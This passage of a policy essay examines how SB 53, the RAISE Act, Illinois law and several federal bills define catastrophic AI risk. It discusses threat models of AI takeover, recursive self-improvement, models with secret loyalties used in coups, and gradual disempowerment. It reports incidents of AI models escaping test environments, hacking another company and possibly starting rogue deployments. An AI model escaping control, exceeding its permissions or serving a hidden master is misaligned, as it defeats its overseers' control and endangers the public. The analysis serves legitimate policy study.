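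ARI wants regulators to set minimum standards and require outside verification, so that companies can't settle these questions themselves. California may be able to do a little of this without new legislation. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in company frameworks as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. More detail would make it easier to tell when a company has broken a commitment, but it wouldn't strengthen weak commitments.

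METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public version understated how much AI progress had accelerated. Readers without the private figures would have struggled to notice this, which shows why outside verification is useful. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. SB 53 allows redactions in the documents it requires, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must generally describe and justify them and keep the unredacted information for five years. The missing figures should therefore still exist if the attorney general later suspects that a company misled the public.

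## Which risks of more capable systems the definition reaches and which it misses

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't list several of the dangers people associate with more capable AI, including faster AI research. The table applies the definition's five questions to seven cases, each in its most typical form.

| Case | Large enough? | One incident? | Foreseeable and material contribution? | Listed route? | Excluded? | Result |
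|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover by an AI system | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No | Covered if foreseeable |
| Recursive self-improvement in a laboratory | Not by itself | Not by itself | Arguable | Not by itself | No | Missed unless it leads to a listed harm |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Perhaps, at the end | No | Hard to show | No | No | Missed |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | Depends on the violence | Probably | Probably | Usually not | Probably not | Mostly missed |
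| Mass job loss | Probably not | No | Hard to show | No | No | Missed |
| Mass manipulation | Usually not | Usually not | Arguable | Usually not | No | Mostly missed |
| Lawful federal use that kills many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if unsupervised | Yes | Excluded |

Of the seven risks in the table, only the violent takeover fits the definition, and only if a developer can foresee it. That count understates how much the definition covers, because the table leaves out engineered pathogens and unsupervised hacking, which the definition covers fairly well.

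The definition misses several risks because SB 53's findings leave out the category they belong to. The working group that advised Newsom divided AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI, but the findings mention only "malicious uses and malfunctions". *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives labour market disruption and single points of failure as examples of systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues use the same three categories and count risks to human autonomy as systemic.

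### Takeover and extinction

The figures in the definition, such as "more than 50 people", are minimums, so an AI system that evaded its developer's control and killed everyone would meet the size test. Human extinction is therefore a catastrophic risk under both laws, even though neither definition uses the word "extinction".

The definition would cover a violent AI takeover even if a court did not treat the whole takeover as one incident. A takeover might consist of hundreds of attacks on several continents over many months, but any one attack that killed more than 50 people would be enough. The single-incident rule excludes large harms made up of small ones, such as a million petty thefts, but a war between people and machines would include many large attacks. It would also involve at least two kinds of conduct the definition lists, because the system would be evading control and its unsupervised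 killings would be murder if a person committed them.

The definition covers an AI takeover only if it also causes enough physical harm or property loss. Suppose an AI system escaped, copied itself around the world and gained so much influence over companies and officials that people could no longer overrule it, all without killing anyone or taking any property. Many people would consider this the worst event in history, but it would fail the size test. If the system also seized $2 billion worth of data centres, the takeover would pass because of the lost property, not because people had lost the ability to govern themselves.

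The definition also gives extinction no more weight than 51 deaths. A developer has the same duties for both and could put them in the same tier of its framework. In the findings section of the AGORA text of SB 53, the legislature states that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but no later section makes this a duty.

Incident reports and penalties would be useless after an extinction, so the law can help only through the assessment a developer makes beforehand. Its protection therefore depends largely on whether the developer has to count extinction as a "foreseeable and material" risk.

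### Foreseeing something that has never happened

No AI system has escaped and killed 50 people, so a developer could argue that such an event is unforeseeable. A California State Assembly staff analysis lends this argument some support. It called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but warned that the consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential".

California's courts have faced a version of this problem. In *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital* (1985), a doctor had been shot in a hospital car park. The state's Supreme Court held that he did not need evidence of earlier, similar attacks, because under a rule requiring it "the first victim always loses".

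The court became stricter in *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), which concerned whether a shopping centre should have hired security guards. Because guards are expensive, the court required strong evidence of danger, which it thought would rarely exist without earlier incidents. Together, the cases suggest that cheap precautions need less proof than expensive ones. SB 53 mostly requires an assessment and some disclosure, which cost little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so by this reasoning fairly modest evidence should be enough. However, both cases were about compensation for injuries, and a court wouldn't have to apply them to a disclosure law.

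The developer also only has to foresee more than 50 casualties, not extinction. An engineer who finds extinction far-fetched may still expect that an escaped model could disable a hospital network, which is enough to include the escape in the company's assessment. So the low threshold, which some critics of SB 1047 disliked, makes it easier to cover an unprecedented disaster. But a company that imagines 60 deaths will probably design its safeguards for a disaster of that size.

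There is now reasonable evidence that models might escape. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. After that, no large developer could credibly call an escape unforeseeable.

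The evidence that an escaped model could kill people is much weaker. No company disclosed an escape in 2026 that injured anyone, and a model that steals test answers may be far from able to resist a serious effort to shut it down. An assessment of this risk therefore has to rely on argument where evidence is missing.

An unprecedented risk can be assessed if the underlying science is understood well enough. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and they knew enough physics to calculate that it wouldn't. AI developers face a similar question without a comparable theory, so their conclusions rest on test results, monitoring and beliefs about how a model will behave in untested situations.

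SB 53 doesn't specify how good a developer's argument for treating a risk as immaterial has to be. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a very low catastrophic risk by automating research. In November, METR agreed with the company in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. A developer could reasonably treat a risk as immaterial after the second review but not after the first. It could also publish the weaker argument without asking METR, and the state would have no set standard to judge it by.

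### Self-improvement inside a laboratory

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest of the seven cases, because the law comes closest to covering it and the evidence is changing fastest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote in June 2026 that this hadn't happened yet and wasn't inevitable.

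Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To find out how much difference this makes, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, benchmark scores and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

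Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference arises either because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

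This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but poor evidence of how far the process will go, and outsiders can do little to get better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

The fear is that the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. As a simple illustration, a year's worth of progress takes six months at double speed. If each further year's worth took half as long as the one before, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, so any amount of progress would fit into twelve months.

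Real research would hit some limit first, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. One company's benchmark scores aren't enough to support a confident forecast of a year, but a year is soon enough that legislatures should take the possibility seriously.

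Faster research is not a catastrophic risk by itself, because it doesn't kill anyone or destroy property and isn't one of the routes to harm that the definition lists. Happening inside a laboratory doesn't exclude it, since the definition covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment".

The law arguably covers self-improvement indirectly. Its definition mentions "a frontier model" twice: the developer's use of a frontier model must contribute to the harm, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things. These don't have to be the same model. Suppose a company uses one model to design another, and the second escapes and kills 60 people. The company's use of the first model contributed to those deaths, so a foreseeable risk of this could count. On this reading, a company should assess automated research as a possible cause of a later escape. Anthropic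 has written that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems.

The weakness is that every company has to make that connection for itself. A developer that sincerely expects its next model to behave well could conclude that automating research creates no foreseeable catastrophe. It would then have no duty under the risk provisions to disclose how much of its research it had automated or how fast its models were improving, so the state would have no warning if the developer was wrong about the next model.

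Faster progress also makes the warnings that do arrive less useful. A large developer normally sends summaries of its internal risk every three months. Those three months would contain half a year's worth of progress at twice the old pace, and two and a half years' worth at ten times the old pace, roughly the time between SB 1047's introduction and the Hugging Face hack.

Better research methods could remove dangerous models from the law's coverage. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today, and AI researchers then make training ten times as efficient. An equally capable model would need only 5 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. SB 53's findings state that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may need another law.

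### Seizing power with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a model that does exactly what its owner wants might be the most useful kind for a coup. Seizing a country by force has always required help from many people, who can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days.

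Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" describes several ways AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve an army or a ministry but would side with its real master in an attempt to seize power. Or a few people could keep a much more powerful system to themselves and use it to out-plan everyone else.

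The definition mostly misses the risk of an AI army that is openly loyal to a leader. If a president orders AI-controlled weapons to kill 5,000 protesters, the systems are acting under human direction, so the killings don't meet the condition that murder occur without meaningful human oversight. The systems aren't evading their user's control either. The death toll is a hundred times the casualty threshold, but the definition doesn't cover the massacre unless the president uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

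The definition covers secret loyalties better because it includes a model evading the control of its developer "or" user. If a chief executive secretly trained a model to obey him, and an army bought it, the model would be evading its user's control if it turned on the army's commanders, even though it was obeying someone at its developer. A foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties could therefore qualify. In practice, the company would be responsible for assessing this risk, and its chief executive would have created it, so a brave employee would be a more promising source of information.

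Keeping a powerful system private does not by itself count as a catastrophic risk under the definition. A company can use a model internally for as long as it likes, and it has to give the state only summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

A coup can also succeed with few casualties. Three protesters died during the failed coup in Moscow in 1991. If the plotters had won without further casualties, they would have controlled a nuclear superpower, but the coup would have been 48 casualties short of meeting the size test.

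An AI law has reason to mention coups even though they are already illegal, because criminal law is a weak deterrent to people who expect to control the courts if they win. A stronger objection is that the argument depends on AI systems able to replace soldiers, police and civil servants on a large scale, and no government has yet handed that much of its security forces over to AI. There is therefore still time to pass a law against AI-enabled coups, and reason to do it early, since it would be hard to pass after one.

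### Losing influence without an incident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require anyone to plot anything. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Labour earns about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers who have jobs and soldiers who are willing to fight. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but the paper attributes much of people's influence to this everyday dependence, and argues that we overlook it because it has never gone away.

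AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on ordinary people. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers or close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. A country that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may feel it is falling behind its rivals. Handing work and control to AI is sensible for each company or country, but together these decisions leave companies and governments with less need for ordinary people and less reason to look after them.

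People might hardly mind disempowerment at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

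The paper also explains why the usual remedies might fail. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. The paper compares this to oil states, whose rulers can often ignore the public because their money comes from oil.

The comparison only partly supports them. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Countries that are already democratic might cope with AI wealth similarly. But Norwegians still run Norway's government, courts and army, and the argument is about what happens when people no longer run these institutions.

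Critics have questioned the scenario's other assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two such accounts, including this one, and observes that they assume AI progress will be uninterrupted. That assumption looks fairly safe after the past year, but it may not hold over the decades a gradual loss of influence might take.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are completely right, and casualties eventually run into billions, their scenario would not meet the definition, for at least three reasons. There is no single incident. The AI systems do what their users ask, so nobody can say they have evaded control. The harm comes from millions of decisions by employers, officials and customers, which makes it very hard to attribute a material share to one developer's model.

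A gradual loss of control might come closer to meeting the definition if it ended in a sudden disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". Suppose AI systems have run a country's food distribution for so long that people no longer know how to run it, and one day the systems fail. Thousands of deaths might then arise from a single incident. But a system that has broken down hasn't necessarily evaded anyone's control, so the failure might still not fit any of the routes to harm that the definition lists. And if a developer only started to assess the danger when such a failure became foreseeable, it might be too late to train people to run a backup.

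### Job loss and manipulation

Mass unemployment could be the most costly of the seven cases that aren't attacks. If 10 million people lost jobs paying $60,000 a year, they would lose $600 billion in wages annually, 600 times the $1 billion threshold. Probably none of that loss would count, because workers generally have no property right in wages for work they haven't done, the layoffs would happen at thousands of companies, and replacing someone at work isn't one of the routes to harm that the definition lists.

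Unemployment also kills people, but the definition would not cover those deaths. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that in the year after experienced male workers in Pennsylvania lost their jobs, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. If millions of workers lost their jobs, a similar effect would cause far more than 50 deaths, but they would be spread across many layoffs, illnesses and months.

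The case for adding job loss to the definition is weak. A model developer can't control whom its customers dismiss, and governments already have tools such as unemployment insurance and retraining. Calling job loss a catastrophic risk would also require developers to write at length about labour economics, in which their safety teams have no particular expertise.

The definition covers manipulation less clearly. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. If a model swung a national election with false stories, it would affect millions of people without injuring them or taking their property, so the harm would fail the size test.

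The definition can cover manipulation through the harm it causes. An unsupervised agent that tricks investors out of more than $1 billion in one scheme commits theft by false pretence, which is on the list. Inciting violence might also qualify, because in California a person who deliberately encourages a killing can be guilty of murder. If unsupervised bots stirred up a mob that killed 60 people, a developer would have to take seriously the argument that the bots' conduct was on the list. The definition omits the political harm of people voting, protesting or staying at home because of something an AI system made up.

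### Lawful killing by the federal government

Of the seven cases, only lawful federal use can pass the first four questions and fail the fifth. Suppose the US military lawfully uses an autonomous weapon that runs on a frontier model, and the weapon kills 200 people with no meaningful supervision. A person who fired the same weapon lawfully wouldn't be guilty of murder, so the case may not fit the listed route. The exclusion for lawful federal activity rules it out either way.

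The exclusion will cover more as AI becomes more capable. A soldier can refuse an order even when it is technically lawful, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this discretion helps keep governments aligned with human values. If AI systems took over more of the fighting and policing, the exclusion would apply to more of the government's use of force, and fewer people could refuse to take part. Governments also have considerable influence over what is lawful, so a group that took power gradually, through legislation and friendly courts, could do a great deal of harm before its use of AI stopped being lawful federal activity.

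### Whether the gaps belong in this law

Some people who study SB 53 think a limited law is the right place to start. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policies. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes the law because it is narrow. Neither fully argues for the way the definition treats advanced AI, though there is a strong case for it.

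The definition already covers the worst outcomes without requiring anyone to decide what AGI is. Extinction, an AI-made plague and a violent takeover all involve more than 50 deaths, and a model that caused them would almost certainly be helping with a weapon, acting unsupervised or evading control. People who disagree about whether AGI is possible can still agree on how to test whether a model will steal money unsupervised. Developers know how to run that kind of test, but they don't know how to measure the decline of human influence. Requiring them to try would probably produce long, vague reports that drew attention away from dangers such as nerve agents.

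Others think the definition applies too late, because it covers the final disaster but not the capability or the loss of influence that leads to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, which would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He writes that it would bring SB 53 closer to "what it should have been in the first place". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends giving the state power to cap self-improvement, and warns that if development goes unchecked, people could lose visibility into AI as well as control over it. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants a separate risk management strategy for automated AI research at the federal level.

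Some of SB 53's original backers apparently also think the law should not stop at concrete harms. A California Legislature analysis names Encode and Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors in 2025, and the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan lists both groups as co-sponsors of AB 1.

Their strongest argument is about timing. Since 1991, US bank regulators have had to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels, well before it runs out of money, because by the time they can foresee a particular failure there may be little left to save. An AI company's ability to automate its own research might also warrant intervention at set levels. If today's model will build the dangerous one, even an accurate and honest assessment of today's model could be nearly useless.

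For self-improvement, this is the better argument. Asking a company how much of its research is done by AI doesn't require a definition of AGI, so it avoids the main worry about naming capabilities, which was that it would start a fight over AGI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are imperfect, but the state would learn more from them than from an assurance that no catastrophe is foreseeable. METR's estimates range widely, which is a reason not to attach severe penalties to a single number.

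The defenders of a narrow definition are probably right to leave out gradual disempowerment, because tax law, labour law and election law all have more influence over the outcome than a definition of catastrophic risk could. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a serious argument, but it offers no plan for stopping the process and says that nobody else has a concrete and plausible one either. It suggests trying to estimate how disempowered people have become, which sounds like a job for public statisticians, since a developer can't observe the whole economy.

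Whether the definition should cover seizures of power is harder to decide. Much of what enables a coup is outside a developer's control, such as whether an army replaces its soldiers. But the developer, or preferably someone independent of it, could at least check the model for secret loyalties and check whether a small group is keeping the best system for itself. Legislators could fairly easily add helping a group seize power illegally to the list of routes. That would do little good if the size test still required the plotters to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or take more than $1 billion in property.

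## Other ways to define the danger in laws and bills

Legislators are trying to close some of the gaps in SB 53's definition. One approach keeps the size test but makes developers report more of what goes wrong. Another adds a capability, usually self-improvement, to the list of dangers. A few bills define the dangerous system itself, and European law replaces the casualty figure with a broader idea of harm. Of the new texts discussed here, only the Illinois and European ones are law. The rest are bills or recommendations whose wording may change.

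People agree more on the remedy than on how to define the danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the state laws. But the law's definition of the danger determines what a framework must cover.

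### Keeping the size test but reporting more incidents

Illinois has the third state law of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The list of critical safety incidents is also the same, so a developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Legislators sent the bill to the governor in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face hack, and it would have covered that hack no better than SB 53 did.

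*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three states' laws, argues that their shared approach, mandatory transparency, is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but it doesn't justify requiring developers to disclose a loss of control only after somebody gets hurt.

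The Illinois definition differs from California's in one way that could matter a lot. Both laws count tangible and intangible property, but California excludes any loss in the value of equity, and Illinois doesn't. If an AI agent wrecked a company's systems and the company's shares lost $50 billion in value, a lawyer in Illinois could argue that the shareholders' property had been damaged. A court might answer that a fall in a share's price doesn't damage the share itself. But Illinois copied most of California's definition word for word, so the court might also think that legislators left out the exclusion on purpose. If lost share value did count, the $1 billion threshold would be very easy to meet for some victims, because a company worth $1 trillion loses that much whenever its shares fall by 0.1%.

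Illinois also starts the 72-hour reporting period differently. It begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. A company whose security team has the evidence but doesn't recognise what it means would find it harder to argue that the period hadn't started. But a company that monitors too little to learn the facts still gets more time.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, goes much further on reporting. It keeps the size test and the single-incident rule but removes the injury requirement for two kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model". The table applies both approaches to events that injure no one.

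| Event | California, New York and Illinois (laws) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | No report | Report |
| A model breaks out of a test and hacks another company | Probably no report | Report, if this counts as loss of control |
| An employee opens a weights file after their permission has expired | No report | Report, on a literal reading |
| A coding agent ignores an instruction and deletes a folder | No report | Arguable |

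The bill would therefore close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, but it could also lead to many trivial reports because it doesn't define loss of control. A narrower version could cover any model that enters a system its developer hadn't authorised it to use, which would include the hack but not the deleted folder.

California bill AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would also require developers to report incidents like those of the past summer. They would have 24 hours to do so, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

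### Changes to the federal list of routes

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also changes the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's weapons route requires expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The federal bill adds a "cyber weapon" to that route and replaces the expert standard with "assistance that is not publicly available". This route doesn't require the model to act unsupervised. If a person spent ten minutes approving a $1.5 billion theft that a model had planned and coded, that approval would probably exclude the theft from SB 53's cyberattack route. Under the federal bill, a foreseeable risk of that theft could count, because the model might have helped to develop a cyber weapon.

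The bill closes one of the worst gaps in SB 53's list but doesn't define "cyber weapon". Security firms test networks with much of the same code that criminals use to break into them. The size test and the requirement of a material contribution would exclude most ordinary security work, but developers would still have to guess which tools count as weapons.

The phrase "not publicly available" is a bigger problem. The bill repeats SB 53's exclusion for public information, which doesn't treat information as public if it is available only from another foundation model. The phrase in the weapons route has no such limit. A developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available because three rival chatbots offer the same help, or even that the help became public on the day it released the model. A court would probably reject the second argument, since accepting it would leave the route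 covering little except secret models. Congress could settle both points by adding "from a source other than a foundation model".

The bill also defines an acceptable level of protection, which SB 53 doesn't. Mitigation is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each. Independent organisations licensed by the government would apply this standard to the largest developers.

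Under that standard, extinction would count as worse than 51 deaths, which it does not under SB 53. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, or about $110 billion at the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per death. The model would need enormous benefits to justify that risk. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the expected harm would fall to about $1.1 billion, but nobody knows how to tell those two probabilities apart. Comparing risks and benefits this way would usefully force assessors to state their assumptions, but it could also make their estimates seem more reliable than they are.

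Vague wording would matter more in this bill than in SB 53, because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also override the three states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027, though it could be introduced again. Other members are working on their own version, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline in November.

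### A definition that protects developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would use a similar definition to shield developers from liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill sets the threshold for a critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

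In this bill, a lower threshold would help developers, because the shield would cover more disasters. Strangely, families could sue under ordinary law if a developer's carelessness led its model to cause three deaths, but the developer could claim immunity if the model caused 300 deaths in one of the ways the bill covers. Supporters could reply that a single disaster might bankrupt a company that had taken reasonable care, and that the bill at least gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans. But legislators should be wary of copying a definition from another bill without checking what legal effect it would have in their own.

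### Adding self-improvement to the list

AB 1 would change California's definition of catastrophe more than any other bill with a realistic chance of passing. Mowshowitz summarises it as a tougher SB 53 in which "RSI [recursive self-improvement] is now treated as a catastrophic risk".

How much this adds depends on where self-improvement goes in the definition. If legislators only added it to the listed routes, the size test would still apply, so self-improvement would count only if the developer foresaw it leading to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. That would help a little, because a company could no longer say that automated research isn't on the list. If self-improvement counted as a catastrophic risk by itself, the developer would have to assess it even if it expected no deaths. Only this stronger version, which fits Mowshowitz's description, would close the gap.

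The bill would also cover more models by lowering the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz. A dangerous model would then be less likely to fall outside the law if its developer found a way to train it with less computation. The bill would define large developers by their spending on frontier AI research (more than $100 million a year) instead of their revenue. Bauer-Kahan's office says developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which is when self-improvement would start.

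Mowshowitz also discusses "dangerous capability," a separate term in AB 1. Wiener's July 2025 draft of SB 53 used the same term, but later amendments removed it, so AB 1 seems to revive part of the compromise that Wiener gave up.

It is hard to define when self-improvement has begun. The Governor of California's recommendations of November 2026, which are neither law nor a bill, describe it as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". Most people would agree that this is self-improvement, but a company could avoid the description by keeping one engineer to choose between two designs the model had produced. SB 53's condition about meaningful human oversight has the same weakness. The description might also apply only when the process was almost complete.

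Other definitions would apply earlier but would be more arbitrary. The table compares three such definitions with what is known about Anthropic, the company for which public evidence is best.

| Where the law could draw the line | Anthropic's position in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model designs its successor without human input | Not reached as of June | One person's token involvement could avoid it |
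| AI progress runs at twice its normal pace because of automation | Close, with METR's main estimate at 1.9 times for the overall speed-up | The estimates range widely, and people can dispute the cause |
| AI research uses more than a set share of the company's computing power | Depends on the share chosen | The company decides what to call research |

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill, on the same day as AB 1. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that it would restrict the computing resources developers can use and require more transparency from them. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance, with officials adjusting the limits over time.

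A limit on computing power avoids some of the argument about what self-improvement is, because regulators would only have to measure how much hardware a company had used, not decide whether a model had designed its successor. But a limit set as a share of a company's computing power is weak if the company is growing. If a developer could use 20% of its computing power for AI research and then bought ten times as many chips, it could do ten times as much research without breaking the cap. Officials could set an absolute limit instead, but that would be much more intrusive.

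A cap also requires someone to decide which research it covers. An experiment that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful, so the company and the state could disagree about whether the experiment counts towards the cap or the safety minimum. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's use of fractional caps. Another OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, supports both bills. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that he wouldn't have a year ago, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

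The governor's recommendations suggest a sensible way to reduce these problems. They call for transparency about automated AI research in general, and for the power to cap only its most dangerous forms. A broad definition does little harm if it mainly leads to a report, so the state could use one to ask every large developer how much research it had automated. It could then use a stricter definition when deciding whether to order a company to stop.

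Even a well-drafted cap would face the objection that faster research isn't a harm. Methods that make AI better at hacking could also lead to better cancer drugs, and slowing them would do harm that casualty figures don't include. This objection is serious against SB 27, much weaker against AB 1's requirement to assess the risk, and strongest against a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the December package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

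### Defining the system instead of the harm

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, targets the kind of system a company builds. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason*, the magazine of the Reason Foundation, made its main objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

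A definition like this would close several gaps. A superintelligent system that took control of companies and governments without killing anyone would not meet SB 53's size test, but a ban on building the system would still apply. Nobody would have to foresee a particular attack or trace a share of the harm to one model. For people who think a superintelligent system would be impossible to control, this is the only kind of definition that applies early enough.

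It also brings back the argument that SB 53 avoided. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows how hard the drafting is. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed people across most tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, and many researchers would reserve "superintelligence" for something far more capable. The definition is also limited to AI that can work autonomously for long periods and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

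Whether a model exceeds humans at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are counted. Suppose an official lists 100 human tasks, 60 done at a desk and 40 done with the hands. A model that beats people at every desk task but can't do anything physical would exceed them at most tasks. If the official splits the same manual work into 80 tasks, the model no longer qualifies, so a company facing a ban would fight hard over the list.

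Definitions based on precursor traits are meant to solve this by covering a system before it becomes superintelligent. Drug law similarly restricts ephedrine because it is an ingredient of methamphetamine. But chemists know how ephedrine becomes methamphetamine, while nobody knows which abilities lead to superintelligence. Drafters therefore tend to choose traits that sound dangerous, and current models may already have them. For example, if the list included unsupervised hacking, GPT-6.2 Astra would be covered.

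Supporters of a ban could argue that a definition covering today's models works as intended if those models are already on the way to something uncontrollable. They could also point out that laws sometimes prohibit things without listing them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it also applies to agents that nobody has invented yet.

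The comparison only partly works, because the convention's ban depends on what a material is for. A laboratory can explain that it needs a small sample of anthrax for a vaccine. Almost every company building advanced AI has a peaceful purpose, and the fear is that its system will be dangerous anyway. An AI ban therefore has to depend on what a system can do, and the penalty for misjudging that would be much higher than under SB 53. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*. It would affect fewer systems but still need a workable definition of self-improvement.

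### The European Union's broader harms

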